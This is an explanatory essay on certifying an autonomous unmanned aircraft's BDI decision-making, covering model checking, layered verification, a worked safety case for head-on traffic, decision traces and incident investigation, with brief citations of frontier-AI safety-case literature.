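Assume-guarantee reasoning, described earlier, joins these pieces. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* writes the last step as

`(ψ ∧ φ) ⇒ ξ`

In the head-on encounter, φ is that the Executive begins emergency avoidance after an alert, ψ covers what the rest of the aircraft must do, and ξ is that the aircraft turns right in time. AJPF establishes only φ, so the applicant also has to justify ψ and the claim that φ and ψ together imply ξ.

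### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues' 2020 framework organises the evidence by dividing an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. The reactions layer makes rapid adjustments in response to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. In normal situations, the rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer, which they illustrate with airmanship, deals with situations that the rules do not cover or in which following a rule would be wrong.

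They review five verification methods, describe where each has been useful, and conclude that none is sufficient alone. They do not match each layer with a single method.

| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Possible with simplified models or special techniques for continuous movement | Widely used | Used on BDI agents, including their ethical choices |
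| Theorem proving | Used on aerospace and control systems | Widely used | Attempted, but less common |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Needs techniques for continuous movement | Main area of use | Needs techniques for complex reasoning |
| Run-time verification | Used | Widely used | Used to monitor whether agents follow norms |
| Testing | Common | Common | No proposals known to them in 2020 |

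They suggest testing an unmanned aircraft's autopilot in a wide range of realistic flights and formally verifying its agent against the Rules of the Air. They call that verification necessary but not sufficient. For the principles layer, they cite the method of ranking emergency options as a first attempt.

The table gives a reason to use explicit reasoning. If a system has explicit ethical rules, Fisher and colleagues would verify those rules. If it does not, they would judge its choices in test scenarios, although they knew of no proposals for testing the layer that makes those choices. Dennis has since proposed scenario probing, but a manufacturer with an opaque controller would still have fewer ways to support its claims about how the controller behaves in emergencies.

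VEC123's flight control system belongs to the reactions layer and most of the Executive's plans belong to the rules layer, but the rule about turning right is in the route planner. An applicant who verified only the Executive would therefore leave part of the rules layer unchecked. Fisher and colleagues call their scheme a framework instead of an architecture partly because the software may not be divided into the same layers.

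### What regulators would have to specify

The framework also gives regulators work to do. Existing rules assume a human reader with human abilities, so Fisher and colleagues suggest that regulators may need separate standards for software that makes decisions. These standards would have to specify:

- which regulations the system must obey;
- what overall result it should produce, such as airspace free of conflicts;
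- what it must never do, including things too obvious to tell a person;
- how much work it must handle, and how quickly.

The last item rules out a system that is safe only because it does nothing. In their example, an automated air traffic controller could avoid every conflict by grounding all aircraft. VEC123 could similarly comply with the head-on rule by abandoning its route whenever it detected another aircraft, however far away. A regulator would have to set limits on both unnecessary and missed manoeuvres.

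Fisher and colleagues also want specifications that engineers can divide among a system's components. The head-on rule gives no detection distance or response time, so engineers cannot derive a sensor requirement from the rule's wording alone. The applicant would have to propose figures and persuade the regulator to accept them.

### A worked case for head-on traffic

An applicant who claims that VEC123 gives way to head-on traffic would need to define "gives way", because the rule requires both aircraft to turn right. The Executive does not poll its detect-and-avoid sensor during the approach, and the simulated encounters involved one intruder on a fixed course. The published design could therefore support a narrower claim, that while cruising, VEC123 turns right early enough to stay at least 500 feet from a single aircraft that approaches head-on and does not change course.

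| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Main assumption | Who must defend it | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula correctly translates the rule | Independent review, with examples of behaviour that should satisfy or violate it | The regulator accepts the applicant's reading of "danger of collision" | Requirements engineers | **Partly filled:** a formula and its justification, but no independent review |
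| The Executive obeys the formula | AJPF check of the plans | The environment model contains every input the Executive can receive | Developer of the agent | **Filled** for the research program |
| The sensor detects the intruder in time | Flight tests with different aircraft, weather and light | The test conditions represent the airspace where the aircraft will fly | Sensor supplier | **Empty:** a placeholder with access to the simulator's true data |
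| The planner's route turns right and keeps its distance | Proof or systematic testing of the planning algorithm | The planner receives accurate positions and speeds | Planner supplier | **Empty**, apart from a right turn in simulation |
| The flight control system follows the route | Control analysis, simulation and flight tests | Wind, weight and speed stay within the tested limits | Flight control supplier | **Nearly empty:** one simulated manoeuvre |

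Only the Executive's row is full, and a manufacturer would still have to repeat that work to aviation software standards. Platzer and Clarke's proof about a collision-avoidance manoeuvre would not fill the planner's row, because it holds only if both aircraft carry out the manoeuvre.

The translation row is only partly filled because the published formula specifies a change of flight phase and leaves the turn to the planner. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which Luckcuck describes, could make the review easier. Engineers write a requirement in restricted English, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. A pilot could then check the English without reading the formula, but would still have to decide whether the English meant the same as the rule.

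The overall claim could be false even if every row were filled. By the earlier rough estimate, VEC123 has about ten seconds to start its turn after detecting an intruder at 20,000 feet. If the sensor supplier and the agent's developer each assumed they could use all ten seconds, both could pass their own tests and the aircraft would still turn too late. The manufacturer has to divide the time between them and justify the combined result.

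The table also covers only normal operation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) says an assurance case must include fallback modes and guarantees that a human operator can intervene when needed. A remote pilot cannot intervene after the radio link fails, so the manufacturer would need an argument for that case that does not rely on intervention. It would also need evidence for encounters on approach, with several aircraft, or with an intruder that turns left.

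### Reviewing plans before approval

Decision traces could be useful at several stages of an aircraft's life. During approval, they can show whether the aircraft passed a test for the right reason. Suppose VEC123 turns right in a simulated encounter, but its trace contains no intruder alert. The Executive may have turned to follow its planned route and avoided the other aircraft by chance, but a recording of the flight path alone would make the test look like a success.

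Certifiers could also use dry runs to ask about situations that the test flights did not include. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests asking the agent about each safety property in this way, in simulation, before engineers connect the software to a robot. It also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training can compare them with the system's requirements. This would help with the translation row, where a pilot would otherwise find it hard to spot the engineers' mistakes.

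### Checking simulated flights against the proof's assumptions

Engineers can compare the trace of a simulated flight with AJPF's environment model to check whether the flight produced an input that the model left out. For example, the model might always supply a route when the Executive requests one, while the simulator's planner sometimes replies that no route is available. The proof would not cover those flights, so engineers would have to add the missing reply to the model and run AJPF again.

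The simulator also records the true positions of both aircraft. If the intruder came within 20,000 feet at 10:42:03 and the trace shows an alert at 10:42:07, the sensor and polling together took four seconds. Comparing these times over many flights would show how much of the ten seconds remained for the rest of the response.

A simulation can be useful for this without being very realistic. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 software faults from a robot's field tests, all but one of which could be reproduced in a low-fidelity simulation. That is encouraging, though the study covers a single robot and faults that were already known. The fuel-belief error was present in VEC123's simulated flights, and nobody noticed it.

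### Investigating incidents

After a near miss, investigators could use the rows of the worked case to decide where to look. They would need the decision trace, the planner's route, the flight-data record and an independent source such as radar.

| What the records show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The Executive polled the sensor but received no alert about a real intruder | Sensor |
| An alert arrived, but the Executive did not begin avoidance | Executive |
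| Avoidance began, but the planned route did not turn right | Planner |
| The route turned right, but the aircraft did not follow it | Flight control system |
| Each component met its requirement, but the aircraft came too close | Translation of the rule, or division of time between components |

An alert without a response would contradict the proof about the Executive. Investigators would then ask whether the aircraft was running the program that AJPF checked, whether its interpreter behaved differently, and whether it received an input outside the environment model.

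An incident can invalidate one part of a safety case and leave others intact. If the aircraft failed to detect an intruder aircraft, for example, the regulator might restrict flights until the applicant provided new evidence about the sensor.

### Approving a changed plan library

Fisher and colleagues list system changes as an unsolved engineering problem, because developers have to track every assumption and work out which evidence needs updating. For a new sensor, the developers would replace the evidence in the sensor row and check whether the Executive could now receive different inputs. For a new plan, they would have to repeat the AJPF checks.

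Old traces can help reviewers see what a new plan changes. Engineers could run the recorded inputs through the old and new plan libraries and list every point where the decisions differ. If a manufacturer added a plan for intruders that turn left, reviewers would expect different decisions in those encounters. A different response to a fuel reading would be a side effect of the new plan.

This comparison works only up to the first different decision in each flight. If the old library turned the aircraft right and the new one turns it left, the recorded sensor readings no longer match where the aircraft would be, and engineers need a simulator to generate new ones. The comparison also covers only situations in the old recordings, so it can supplement the repeated AJPF checks but cannot replace them.

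A program that changed its own plans would make this process much harder. Fisher and colleagues discuss a home robot that learns new behaviour. Someone would have to assess that behaviour either while the robot was out of use or quickly enough to do so during operation. They also point out that current methods usually assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that doesn't change during a system's life. A fixed plan library at least prevents the Executive's behaviour from adding to that set between approvals.

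### What recorded flights cannot prove

Traces cannot prove that a system would behave well in situations they don't record. Fisher and colleagues explain this for methods that build a model of a system from logs of its past behaviour. Even if a model checker verifies that model, the result applies only to the behaviour in the logs.

Successful flights can support a statistical claim, but aviation requires a very large number of them. If catastrophic failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit of one per billion flight hours would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours, and a significant change to the software could require starting again.

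AJPF can fill this gap for the Executive, but traces cannot fill it for the sensor. However many responses to alerts the traces explain, engineers cannot tell from them how often the sensor failed to produce an alert unless they also have an independent record of the other aircraft.

### When reasons take the place of evidence

The strongest objection to using decision traces in certification is that persuasive reasons may be accepted in place of evidence of safe performance. Safety cases already carry this risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes criticism that they can give false assurance because an adequate case is very difficult to produce or review effectively. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, in which developers may look for information that confirms what they already believe.

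A BDI agent could make the problem worse, because its explanations are easy to follow and concern the Executive, the component that already has the best evidence. A certifier who had read a clear account of why the aircraft turned might pay less attention to the missing sensor evidence. A manufacturer with an opaque controller and extensive sensor tests could have a safer aircraft but present a less convincing case.

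Explicit reasons help people find out which assumption failed. If an opaque controller turns too late, engineers know that something went wrong but may have to investigate the whole system. With VEC123, they could compare the times of the alert, the command and the turn. A run-time monitor can help identify failed assumptions during operation. The one in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) reports which of a robot's assumptions about its environment have failed. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise monitor a neural network's output against the assumption they generate for it, because they consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network satisfies that assumption.

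This is a good argument for recording reasons, but it does not fully answer the objection. Finding the failed assumption after a near miss helps to prevent the next one, but the regulator has to decide before the first flight. A monitor also needs a list of assumptions to test, and *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) says that developers rarely document them fully. Reasons should therefore count as evidence about the Executive's decisions, and the other rows should need their own evidence. Certifiers could also examine the sensor, planner and flight control results before reading the agent's explanations.

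As a further safeguard, the applicant can search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies them and tests the classification on a case for software that decides whether small drones may fly. People outside the development team should take part in the search. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers of a published safety case for an AI model found poorly defined terms, missing steps in the reasoning and unresolved defeaters.

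The worked case has a possible defeater in one of its supporting properties. To receive an alert, the Executive has to keep polling the detect-and-avoid sensor, and Webster and colleagues report a successful check of this formula:

`□((¬B flightPhase(cruise) ∧ ¬B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) ∨ □◇B polled(das))`

Here `das` is the sensor. According to their notes, the Executive polls it only in the cruise and emergency-avoid phases. But because of the second "always", the formula requires an aircraft that has entered cruise to keep polling for the rest of the run, even after it lands. The formula and the notes are compatible only if flights never leave those phases or an old `polled(das)` belief stays in the database. In the second case, the formula could hold even if the Executive had stopped polling during cruise and so would not detect an oncoming aircraft. The published formula may also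 contain a misprint. A reviewer could settle this by asking for the exact formula that AJPF checked and a trace of one complete flight.
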